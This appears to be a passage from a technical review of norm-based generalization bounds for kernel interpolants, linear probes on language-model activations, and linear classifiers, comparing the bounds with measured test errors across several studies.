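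They also compared the exact interpolant with a classifier trained on the same data by an iterative solver that stopped once it made no training mistakes. On the well-separated data without added noise, the interpolant had a larger norm but the same test error. Part of the difference in norm is due to scale, because a classifier can label every point correctly with margins well below 1, while the interpolant has a margin of exactly 1 on every point.

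### Near-exponential growth, eventually

Belkin and colleagues proved a lower limit on the norm for Gaussian kernels and noisy labels. Suppose a classifier labels every training point correctly and gives at least a fixed share of them a margin above some positive threshold. With high probability its norm then exceeds

A·exp(B·n^(1/d)),

where d is the number of input features and A and B are positive constants. The proof uses the fat-shattering dimension, as the 1999 margin bounds did. Fitting noisy labels requires this dimension to grow in proportion to n. For Gaussian-kernel classifiers of norm at most W, however, it grows no faster than (log W)^d, so W has to be huge.

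Most bounds for kernel methods contain a power of the norm divided by a power of n, so on noisy data they go to infinity as n grows. But the theorem is a poor guide to ordinary sample sizes. With d = 50, as in the artificial data, going from a thousand points to a million raises the exponent n^(1/50) only from 1.15 to 1.32. With the 784 pixels of MNIST, the exponent barely changes. The measured norms did rise quickly with n, which is stronger evidence at these sizes than the theorem.

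The true norms may be even larger than the measured ones. Belkin and colleagues warn that the linear system for the interpolant is numerically delicate, so its computed norm is only a lower limit. Iterative solvers can also understate the norm if they stop too early. With the Gaussian kernel, Belkin and colleagues' solver needed 20 passes through MNIST to fit the original labels and 873 to fit random ones. A cap of 100 passes would therefore make the norm look too small only for the random labels, where it should be largest. The Laplacian kernel needed 4 passes for the original labels and 7 for the random ones.

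### The small gain from stopping early

Belkin and colleagues trained on six real data sets with their original labels and recorded the test error after 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 passes. The table compares the lowest of these errors with the test error of the exact interpolant.

| Data set | Gaussian: lowest | Gaussian: interpolant | Laplacian: lowest | Laplacian: interpolant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.21% | 1.24% | 1.57% | 1.57% |
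| CIFAR-10 | 50.74% | 51.56% | 48.79% | 48.75% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 23.82% | 24.30% | 23.47% | 23.54% |
| TIMIT | 36.56% | 36.61% | 36.50% | 36.51% |
| HINT-S (noisy speech) | 13.10% | 13.67% | 12.67% | 12.65% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 36.15% | 38.75% | 34.20% | 33.95% |

The largest gain from early stopping is 2.6 points, on 20 Newsgroups with the Gaussian kernel, and eight of the twelve gains are below 0.1 points or negative. These figures slightly overstate the benefit, because the stopping time was chosen using the test set. So on these problems, stopping an iterative solver early prevents very little overfitting, although the norm of its solution can be far below that of the interpolant.

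This contrasts with the simulation by Wu and colleagues, in which fitting every noisy label clearly harmed a linear classifier. Label noise alone does not explain the difference, because although the simulation's labels were much noisier than MNIST's, TIMIT's are noisy too. The features seem to determine how much fitting a wrong label harms predictions on other inputs.

### More data

Adding training points can't shorten the weight vector of the minimum-norm interpolant or the hard-margin support vector machine, because any vector that fits the larger set also fits the smaller one. The data radius can't fall either. For these classifiers, the product of weight norm and data radius therefore stays the same or rises as the training set grows, while test error usually falls. The bound can fall with test error only because it divides this product by √n.

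The quantity ‖w‖R/√n can stop depending on the sample size and the labels. As the width σ of a Gaussian kernel shrinks, the kernel matrix approaches the identity and the squared norm yᵀK⁻¹y approaches n, so ‖w‖R/√n approaches 1 for any n and any labels. The classifier is still reasonable, because the nearest training point dominates the score of a new input and the prediction is that point's label. With ten digits, the same holds when each digit has its own weight vector.

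Belkin and colleagues measured the test error of this nearest-neighbour rule on MNIST, alongside that of an interpolant with a sensible width.

| Training images | Nearest neighbour, no added noise | Nearest neighbour, 10% noise | Gaussian interpolant, no added noise | Gaussian interpolant, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 14.6% | 28.9% | 9.4% | 21.0% |
| 3,000 | 7.7% | 22.8% | 4.1% | 14.0% |
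| 15,000 | 4.6% | 21.2% | 2.1% | 12.2% |

In the narrow-kernel limit, ‖w‖R/√n is 1 in every row of the two nearest-neighbour columns, although the test error ranges from 4.6% to 28.9%. At the sensible width, label noise and larger samples both raise the norm, but noise raises the test error and larger samples lower it, so a large norm can result from either bad labels or plenty of data.

### An exact calculation for regression

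For regression with squared loss, Wang and colleagues derived how the norm and the test error move together. In one of their examples, each input has d = 500 independent features with variance 1, and each label is ⟨β*,x⟩ plus noise of variance 1, where β* is the true weight vector and ‖β*‖² = 10. Training returns the least-squares solution if n exceeds d and the minimum-norm interpolant if it does not. Let N be the average squared norm of the result. The excess risk, meaning the average squared error above the lowest possible, is approximately

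N − 10 if n > d, and √((N − 9)² + 40) − 1 if n < d.

The table gives values from their theory for several sample sizes. It uses the typical input norm, √500 ≈ 22.4, for R.

| n | Weight norm, √N | ‖w‖R/√n | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50 | 3.35 | 8.25 |
| 250 | 2.45 | 3.46 | 6.00 |
| 450 | 4.24 | 4.47 | 10.00 |
| 600 | 3.87 | 3.54 | 5.00 |
| 1,000 | 3.32 | 2.35 | 1.00 |
| 5,000 | 3.18 | 1.01 | 0.11 |

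Over these six sample sizes, the norm's rank correlation with excess risk is 0.07. Dividing the norm by √n raises the correlation to 0.6, but 1/√n on its own reaches 0.73, so most of the agreement comes from the sample size. Unlike 1/√n, the norm peaks along with the excess risk near n = d, where the solution is least stable.

Regularisation can reverse the relationship. Wang and colleagues show that with the best penalty in this example, the excess risk and the average squared norm always add up to 10, so a larger average squared norm always means a better predictor. With almost no data, the solution stays near zero and the excess risk is close to 10. As the sample grows, the solution grows towards β* and its error falls.

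They also fixed the number of training points, n, and varied the size of the model by giving it p random nonlinear features of the input. Once p exceeds n, adding features lowers both the norm and the excess risk of the minimum-norm interpolant. The excess risk is linear in the squared norm, so the norm tracks test error very well in this range. When p is less than n, the excess risk first falls and then rises as the norm grows.

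Wang and colleagues prefer the Euclidean norm to two measures that use only the inputs, degrees of freedom and an effective number of parameters, because these cannot change when the labels do. They do not claim that the norm is the best measure of capacity.

All of this concerns squared error, and a regression model can have a large squared error and still give most scores the right sign. The formulas show that the norm and the error can rise together or move in opposite directions, but not how often each happens in classification.

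### Probes on language models

Linear probes are linear classifiers trained on a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for a piece of text. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) trained probes to detect, for example, whether a sentence refers to a man or a woman. They stated the norm bound in the form above, with R as the radius of the smallest ball containing the data, and measured how the generalisation gap changed with n.

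They measured performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. If two positives have scores of 3 and 1 and two negatives have scores of 2 and 0, three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. Multiplying the weights by ten doesn't change the AUC, just as it doesn't change test error. The gap here is training AUC minus test AUC.

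In these runs, 30% of the sentences contained a demographic marker and the other 70% had random labels. The probes were logistic regressions on activations from six language models. Hai and Li plotted the logarithm of the gap against the logarithm of n and fitted a straight line. The norm term has a slope of −0.5 on this plot if ‖w‖ and R are fixed.

| | Slope | Change in the value when n quadruples |
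|---|---|---|
| Gap at C = 1 | −0.06 to −0.12, typically −0.09 | falls by about 12% |
| Gap at C = 0.01 | −0.29 to −0.37 | falls by 33% to 40% |
| Norm term with ‖w‖ and R fixed | −0.5 | halves |

The shallow slope does not violate the bound, which is only an upper limit, and the norm was not fixed. Hai and Li suggest that the probe uses a larger norm when n is small, but they did not measure the norm. If it fell as n grew, ‖w‖R/√n would fall even faster than 1/√n, making the slope steeper. A norm that grows with n would explain a shallow slope.

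There is good reason to expect such growth. With C fixed, regularisation gets weaker as n rises. The probe also has more random labels to fit, and the training AUC in these runs stayed near 1. In the extreme case of n perpendicular inputs of length R with random labels, the exact logistic solution at a fixed C gives every training point the same margin m, whatever n is. Its norm is m√n/R, so ‖w‖R/√n equals m at every sample size. The gap between training and test AUC is also constant, because the training AUC is 1 and the test AUC is 0.5.

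The random labels also limit how small the gap can get. A positive and a negative sentence both lack a marker with probability 0.7² = 0.49, and no probe can order such a pair better than chance, so the test AUC cannot exceed about 0.755. As long as the training AUC stays at 1, the gap stays above about 0.245 and cannot keep shrinking like 1/√n. With n = 300, cross-validated AUC was between 0.67 and 0.73, so the gap was already fairly close to this minimum.

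Stronger regularisation gave a steeper slope, as expected if it limits how many random labels the probe can fit. But C = 0.01 does not fix the norm either, because λ still falls in proportion to 1/n. These slopes therefore show that a fixed-norm bound is a bad guide to how fast the gap shrinks at a fixed C, but not whether ‖w‖R/√n tracks the gap. A direct test would record ‖w‖R/√n at each n and plot it beside the gap, or train with a fixed limit on ‖w‖.

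### How preprocessing changes R

Hai and Li standardised the activations before training, as many practitioners do. Standardising subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so the root-mean-square norm of the training inputs is exactly √d, where d is the number of features. This norm is 27.7 for 768 activations and doubles with four times as many. The norm product does not contain d explicitly, but after standardisation it depends on d through R. A thousand features of almost pure noise may barely affect R at their original tiny scale, but after standardisation they affect it as much as a thousand useful ones.

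Hai and Li used an index of how much of the total variance in language models' activations lies in the single widest direction. They had shown that, in a simple model, a higher index means an easier classification problem. On real activations, with the share of marked sentences fixed, the index's rank correlation with the probes' AUC was only between −0.34 and 0.36. They attribute this to dominant directions of variation that carry no information about the label. Such directions also increase R, but a good probe need not use them.

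Hai and Li found that a different measure worked much better: the distance between the two class means divided by the spread of the activations in the direction that best separates the classes. Rescaling the features does not change this ratio. Across 24 combinations of model and attribute, its rank correlation with AUC was 0.85 when 30% of sentences had markers and 0.76 when 50% did. The ratio requires labels, and the AUC values at 30% covered a narrow range. Still, the result suggests that spread matters mainly in the direction the classifier uses, whereas R combines all directions.

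A shared offset can also inflate R. Suppose all activations have a first coordinate of 100 and a second coordinate of 1 or −1, depending on the label. For w = (0, 1), the norm product is just over 100 if R is the largest input norm, but 1 if R is the radius of the smallest ball around the data. Subtracting the mean removes this discrepancy, so two studies of the same activations can report very different products if only one centres the data.

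A few very large inputs cause a bigger problem, because R is the largest input norm. They can also make R grow with the sample size. For example, suppose the input norm exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1. The largest norm among n inputs is then typically about n^(1/3), while the root-mean-square norm stays near 1.7.

| n | Typical largest norm, R | R/√n | Root-mean-square norm/√n |
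|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.32 | 0.055 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.0017 |

Increasing the sample size a thousandfold shrinks the version with the root-mean-square norm by a factor of 32, but the version with the maximum by a factor of only about 3. The version with the maximum would therefore decline slowly even if the weight norm stayed the same.

Dividing every input by its own norm removes this problem and does not change the predictions of a classifier without a bias. In the earlier example, where the feature is 1 or 100 for one class and −1 or −100 for the other, it reduces (R/γ)² from 10,000 to 1, although the classification problem is as easy as before.

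The scale of the features affects ‖w‖ even with a Gaussian kernel, for which R is always 1, because it determines how close two inputs are relative to the kernel width σ. For two nearby inputs with opposite labels, the norm is about 2σ divided by the distance between them, so doubling the width doubles the norm. Belkin and colleagues scaled pixels to between 0 and 1 but standardised the TIMIT features, and they used cross-validation to choose a width of 5 for MNIST and 16 for TIMIT. Within each data set, the norms are comparable across noise levels because the features and width stay the same. A difference in norm between MNIST and TIMIT, however, could come from the scaling and the width as well as from the labels.

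## How close does the bound come to the real error, and can a sharper one come closer?

Suppose three classifiers have test errors of 2%, 3% and 4%. A bound that gives 20%, 30% and 40% is ten times too large but ranks them correctly. A bound that gives 5%, 4.5% and 4.2% is at most three points too high but ranks them in reverse. How close a bound is to the test error therefore doesn't determine how well it tracks that error across classifiers. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, remarks that a loose bound may still have the right "shape" for choosing C.

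### Values on real data

The norm term 2‖w‖R/√n reaches 1 when the norm product ‖w‖R reaches √n/2, which is about 16 for 1,000 training points and 122 for 60,000. The Gaussian-kernel interpolant that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues fitted to the 60,000 MNIST images had a norm product of about 220, so its norm term is 1.8, while its measured test error was 1.2%. If the inputs of their wavelet version also have norm 1, its norm term is 3.2, while its error was 0.6%. These are ten-class classifiers, to which the two-class bound does not strictly apply, but correcting for that would hardly close so large a gap.

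Burges's bound and the radius-margin criterion of von Luxburg and colleagues were also far larger than the errors.

### Averaging over perturbed weights

Langford's tutorial uses a PAC-Bayes margin bound, which can be much lower for the same margins. It bounds the error of a randomised classifier that draws a new weight vector for every prediction. Each vector is μw/‖w‖ plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 in every coordinate, where μ > 0.

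Let γ = y⟨w,x⟩/(‖w‖‖x‖), the geometric margin divided by the input's own length. The perturbed vector's margin on x, divided by ‖x‖, is μγ plus a standard normal random number. It therefore mislabels the point with probability Φ(−μγ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Let q be the average of this probability over the training set and p its average over new points. With probability at least 1 − δ, every w and every μ with p > q satisfy

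q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ (μ²/2 + log((n + 1)/δ))/n.

The bound is the largest p that satisfies the inequality, and it is easy to compute. The term μ²/2 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, between the perturbed weights and the same noise centred at zero. Because the noise is identical in both, the divergence depends only on the shift of the centre, and the number of features does not appear in it. A larger μ makes the randomised classifier more like w but increases this term. The user can choose the best μ after training because the bound holds for all values of μ at once.

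A point with margin 1 and norm R has γ = 1/(‖w‖R), so μ must be a few times the norm product ‖w‖R for the randomised classifier to label such points reliably. The norm bound also depends on this product, but the constants here are smaller. The table uses n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and a norm product of 5, so γ = 0.2 for a point with margin 1. The values for the norm bound include its confidence term.

| Training points | Norm bound | PAC-Bayes, randomised classifier | PAC-Bayes doubled, for w itself |
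|---|---|---|---|
| All have γ = 0.2 | 14% | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| 95% have γ = 0.2, 5% have γ = −0.2 | 19% | 9% | 18% |

Most of the gain comes from the left side of the inequality. When q is near zero, even a slightly higher p would make the observed q very unlikely, so the bound falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n.

The last column applies to the original classifier. If w mislabels a point, γ is at most zero and the randomised classifier mislabels it at least half the time, so the test error of w is at most 2p. With 5% of training points on the wrong side, this doubling cancels nearly all of the gain. Langford avoids the doubling by assuming that w does no worse than its randomised version, which may be true in practice but is not always true.

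Langford trained support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel on 70% of each of eight data sets from the public UCI repository, which had between 145 and 1,428 examples each, and computed a test-set bound from the mistakes on the other 30%. The PAC-Bayes bound was tight enough to be informative, whereas Langford says margin bounds have traditionally been too loose for practical use. It was still looser than the test-set bound, even when all the data was used for training. A bound based on the number of support vectors also did poorly.

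Small samples are part of the difficulty. With Langford's failure probability of 1% and 102 training points, the term log((n + 1)/δ)/n alone is about 0.09. By comparison, the whole test-set bound is about 11% for a classifier that makes no mistakes on the remaining 43 points.

A large sample does not make the bound useful if the norm product is also large. If we treat the MNIST interpolant as a two-class classifier, all its margins are exactly 1, so γ = 1/220 on every training point. The PAC-Bayes bound is then above 50%, the expected error of random guessing, for every μ.

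### A good classifier in a bad class

Better constants may not be enough to bring the bound close to the real error. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained five-layer networks on MNIST. The test error fell as n^(−0.43), while two published norm bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. They then built a simple linear example to show what goes wrong.

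Each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal is 2yu, where y is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise has D independent Gaussian coordinates of variance 32/D, so its squared length is about 32. Training starts with the weights at zero and adds yᵢxᵢ to them once for each training point. The table shows the resulting margins for D = 1,000n.

| Point | From the signal | From the noise | Margin |
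|---|---|---|---|
| Training point | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| New point | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | about 4 |
| Training point with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 | −28 |

Each training point's noise is aligned with that point's own contribution to w. A new point has made no contribution to w, so its noise isn't aligned with w. The signal therefore determines the prediction, and the test error is about 0.004%.

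The weight norm is 6√n. Dividing w by 36 brings the training margins to about 1 and the norm to √n/6. Since R is about 5.7, the norm term is 1.9 at every sample size. (The signal gets shorter as n grows, so each n is a separate problem and not a larger sample from the same one.)

Shrinking the class of weight vectors might tighten the bound. Nagarajan and Kolter shrink it as far as possible, to the vectors that training returns on typical samples, all of which have tiny test error. They then ask how large the gap between test error and sample error can be across all vectors in this class and all typical samples, since this is what a uniform convergence bound controls.

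Any uniform bound on the gap between sample error and test error must be almost 1 here. Reversing the noise in every point of a sample S gives a sample S′, which is exactly as likely as S because Gaussian noise is symmetric. The classifier trained on S mislabels all of S′, even though its test error is near 0. A uniform bound may fail on a share δ of samples, but on the rest it must hold for every classifier. For δ up to ¼, the rest include some S together with its S′, so the bound must cover a classifier with a test error near 0 and a sample error of 1.

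Setting the noise weights to zero would leave a classifier with very few parameters, and therefore a good bound, but it would no longer be the trained classifier. Nagarajan and Kolter also leave open whether uniform convergence works when training includes an explicit penalty, as it did for most of the classifiers in the earlier sections.

### Bounds that see only the fitted vector

*Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (Bartlett and Long, 2020) points out a gap in this argument. In the example, a classifier with low test error does badly on some samples. To guarantee low test error, a bound only has to rule out the opposite case, where a classifier does well on the sample but has high test error. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem does not cover such one-sided bounds, but they show that it does cover the usual PAC-Bayes bounds.

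Bartlett and Long therefore consider any upper bound on excess risk (the test loss minus the lowest possible) that uses only the fitted vector, the sample size n and δ. They study the minimum-norm interpolant in regression with squared loss. The bound must hold for every distribution in a broad class, and it must not grow by more than a constant factor when the sample grows to at most twice its size. For any such bound, they prove that there are distributions with Gaussian inputs on which the interpolant's excess risk is at most of order 1/√n, but for most sample sizes the bound exceeds a fixed positive constant with probability at least 1/2.

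The proof pairs an easy problem with a hard one that produces the same fitted vectors. In the hard problem, every training and test input is drawn from a pool fixed in advance, and each draw gets a new noisy label. With 10,000 training draws from a pool of 10,000, about 37% of the pool appears exactly once in the training set. On those inputs the interpolant predicts the single noisy label it was fitted to, so its expected squared error is twice the noise variance, while the best predictor's error equals the noise variance. The interpolant's excess risk is therefore at least about 37% of the noise variance.

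In the easy problem, every input is a new Gaussian draw, and its label is the average of a random number of noisy labels, with that number chosen to match the repeats in the hard problem. A repeated input with several labels gives the same fit as one input with their average, so the fitted vector and the number of distinct inputs each have the same distribution in both problems. A bound computed from the fitted vector must be large to be valid for the hard problem, so it is also large for the easy one.

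The result covers bounds that depend only on ‖w‖ and n, but it concerns squared loss, not classification. A bound could also avoid the result by using the sample itself, where repeated inputs would reveal the hard problem, or by assuming Gaussian inputs, which rules out the pool.

### Covariance in place of the radius

*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) studies linear regression with Gaussian inputs. Its bound for the Euclidean norm implies that every vector w that fits the training labels exactly has an expected squared error of at most roughly ‖w‖²T/n on new points. T is the trace of the inputs' covariance matrix, which is the sum of the features' variances. For centred inputs, T equals the inputs' average squared norm, so √T takes the place of R.

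The bound can be very accurate in an extreme case. Suppose the labels are pure noise with variance σ², and there are so many tiny features that any two inputs are almost perpendicular and each has squared length T. The minimum-norm interpolant then has squared norm nσ²/T, and the bound is σ². The true squared error is also σ², because a new input is almost perpendicular to all the training inputs and the prediction is therefore close to zero. A bound twice as large could not show that the interpolant is close to the best predictor. Koehler and colleagues use this accuracy to recover a known result on benign overfitting, where a model fits noisy labels perfectly and still predicts almost as well as possible.

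Zhou, Koehler and colleagues (2022), in *A Non-Asymptotic Moreau Envelope Theory for High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, extend the argument to classification. The inputs are Gaussian, and the label depends on x through at most k directions, plus independent noise. Let L(w) be the average squared hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin)², on new points and L̂(w) the same average on the training set. With probability at least 1 − δ, every w, with any bias, satisfies

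(1 − ε)·L(w) ≤ (√L̂(w) + C(w)/√n)²,

where

C(w) = ‖w‖(√T + 2√(v log(8/δ))),

ε = 8τ√((k(log(2n/k) + 1) + log(48/δ))/n).

T is now the sum of the variances that remain after removing the k directions that affect the label, and v is the largest of those variances. When the variance is spread over many directions, the term containing v is small and C(w) is close to ‖w‖√T. τ limits how far rare, very large losses can dominate the average. The correction ε accounts for learning the k useful directions and shrinks as n grows.

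The right side has this form because, in the proof, the training scores behave like scores on n new points, each shifted by some amount. The shifts represent fitted noise, and their squares add up to at most C(w)², so they can lower the root-mean-square slack by at most C(w)/√n. Since √L is the root-mean-square slack on new points, it is at most √L̂ + C(w)/√n, apart from the correction.

For other losses, Zhou and colleagues use the Moreau envelope, the lowest loss reachable from a score s if shifting it to u costs θ(u − s)². The envelope's test average is at most the training loss plus θC(w)²/n, apart from a small correction. For a 1-Lipschitz loss such as the hinge, the envelope is at most 1/(4θ) below the loss itself. Choosing the best θ gives

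test loss ≤ training loss + C(w)/√n,

again up to a small correction. This is half the usual norm term, because the standard proof loses a factor of 2 in symmetrisation and contraction.

### An accurate bound on the wrong quantity

The squared hinge loss is never smaller than the 0–1 loss, so the theorem also bounds test error. However, the bound can be close to the true loss and still far above the test error, as in the example with reversed noise. The inputs there are not exactly Gaussian, but the formula still makes sense. With the weights divided by 36, a new point has a margin of about 4/36, so the true squared hinge loss is about (32/36)², or 0.79. If C(w) uses only the noise part of w, the right side of the bound is also about 0.8, while the test error is 0.004%.

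Rescaling w does not help. Larger weights raise C(w), smaller ones raise the training loss, and the minimum stays near 0.8.

A low test loss is more informative about test error when it is close to the lowest possible loss. Zhou and colleagues prove this for labels that depend on a single direction w*, where the more likely label always agrees with the sign of ⟨w*,x⟩. If the test squared hinge loss of classifiers without a bias approaches the lowest possible, their test error approaches that of w*, even with noisy labels.

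### Simulations with three kinds of features

Zhou and colleagues tested the bound along the regularisation path by fitting linear classifiers to 100 training points with the squared hinge loss and a squared-norm penalty. The probability of the label +1 was 1/(1 + e^(−(5x₁ + 3))), so the label depended only on the first feature. They changed how the variance was spread over the other features.

The theory predicts that fitting every label does little harm if the effective rank of the remaining features is much larger than n. The effective rank is the square of the sum of the variances, divided by the sum of their squares. If the variances are equal, it is the number of features. The ranks in the table follow from the variances used.

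| Other features | Effective rank | Test loss as regularisation weakens | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 119, all with variance 1 | 119 | falls, then rises until it can exceed that of a trivial predictor | close to the test loss |
| 1,999, all with variance 0.0025 | 1,999 | falls, then stays flat | close along the whole path |
| 1,999, the j-th feature having variance 1/j² | 5 | falls, then rises | close until the loss starts to rise, then far too high |

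In the middle row, the weight norm keeps rising as regularisation weakens, but the training loss falls at a matching rate, so the bound stays flat, as does the test loss. Someone looking only at the norm product would have expected the test loss to rise. The last row covers the part of the path where the classifier overfits, and there the bound rises more than the test loss does.

They repeated the experiment with eight feature distributions, including discrete and heavy-tailed ones. The curves kept their shapes, although the gap between bound and loss was wider for the heavy-tailed ones. The proof still requires exactly Gaussian features, and all the data were artificial. The classifiers came from scikit-learn's LinearSVC, so the earlier doubt about early stopping applies to the weakly regularised end of each path.

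The plotted curves also omit part of the guarantee, because they replace the correction 1 − ε with a constant close to 1. If every label has a probability of at least 10% at every input, the paper's estimate gives τ = 160. With k = 1 and δ = 0.05, ε then drops below 1 only when n exceeds about 43 million. A smaller τ may well be valid, but the proved inequality gives no guarantee for 100 points. A user would also have to know which directions affect the label to compute T.

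Zhou and colleagues can make the bound asymptotically exact for the vector that training returns under a norm limit by replacing C(w) with a local version. The local version is computed only over vectors that agree with w on the useful directions and whose scores vary no more than those of w in the other directions. It depends on much more than the length of w.

### An exact calculation of the test error

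With a fully specified distribution, one can skip the bound and calculate the error itself. Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues (2020), in *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons*, do this for inputs with d independent standard Gaussian features and noiseless labels, y = sign⟨w*,x⟩. The test error of any w is then

(1/π) arccos(⟨w,w*⟩/(‖w‖‖w*‖)),

which is the angle between w and w* as a share of 180 degrees. The length of w cancels.

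Aubin and colleagues prove that, for any convex loss with a squared-norm penalty, this angle converges to a value given by a few scalar equations as n and d grow with n/d fixed. The formula closely matched simulations with 1,000 features. With the best λ, logistic regression came extremely close to the lowest error any method could achieve from the same data. The hinge loss was only slightly worse, but squared loss never came close to that minimum.

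When n/d is large, the error of the tuned logistic and hinge classifiers, and of the widest-margin classifier, falls in proportion to d/n, the best possible rate. Aubin and colleagues compare this with Rademacher and margin bounds, which fall in proportion to √(d/n). With a hundred times as much data, the real error would fall a hundredfold but the bounds only tenfold.

The norm bound with ramp loss does worse still. Apply it to w* itself, whose test error is exactly zero, and give w* the length that makes the bound smallest. Inputs have norm close to √d, and many lie near the boundary, so a short vector has a high ramp loss and a long one has a high norm term. Without the confidence term, the best compromise is:

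| Training points per feature, n/d | Norm bound for w* | True test error of w* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92% | 0% |
| 100 | 55% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 0% |

The bound falls only as (d/n)^(1/4). Larsen and Schalburg's 2025 margin bound, which is optimal in the worst case, improves this to (d/n)^(1/3), ignoring logarithms and constants.

A bound based on the number of features, d, comes closer to the real error here. For a classifier that makes no training mistakes, the standard VC bound is of order (d/n)·log(n/d), which matches the true rate except for the logarithm. The number of features measures complexity well in this problem because the features all have the same variance and n is larger than d.
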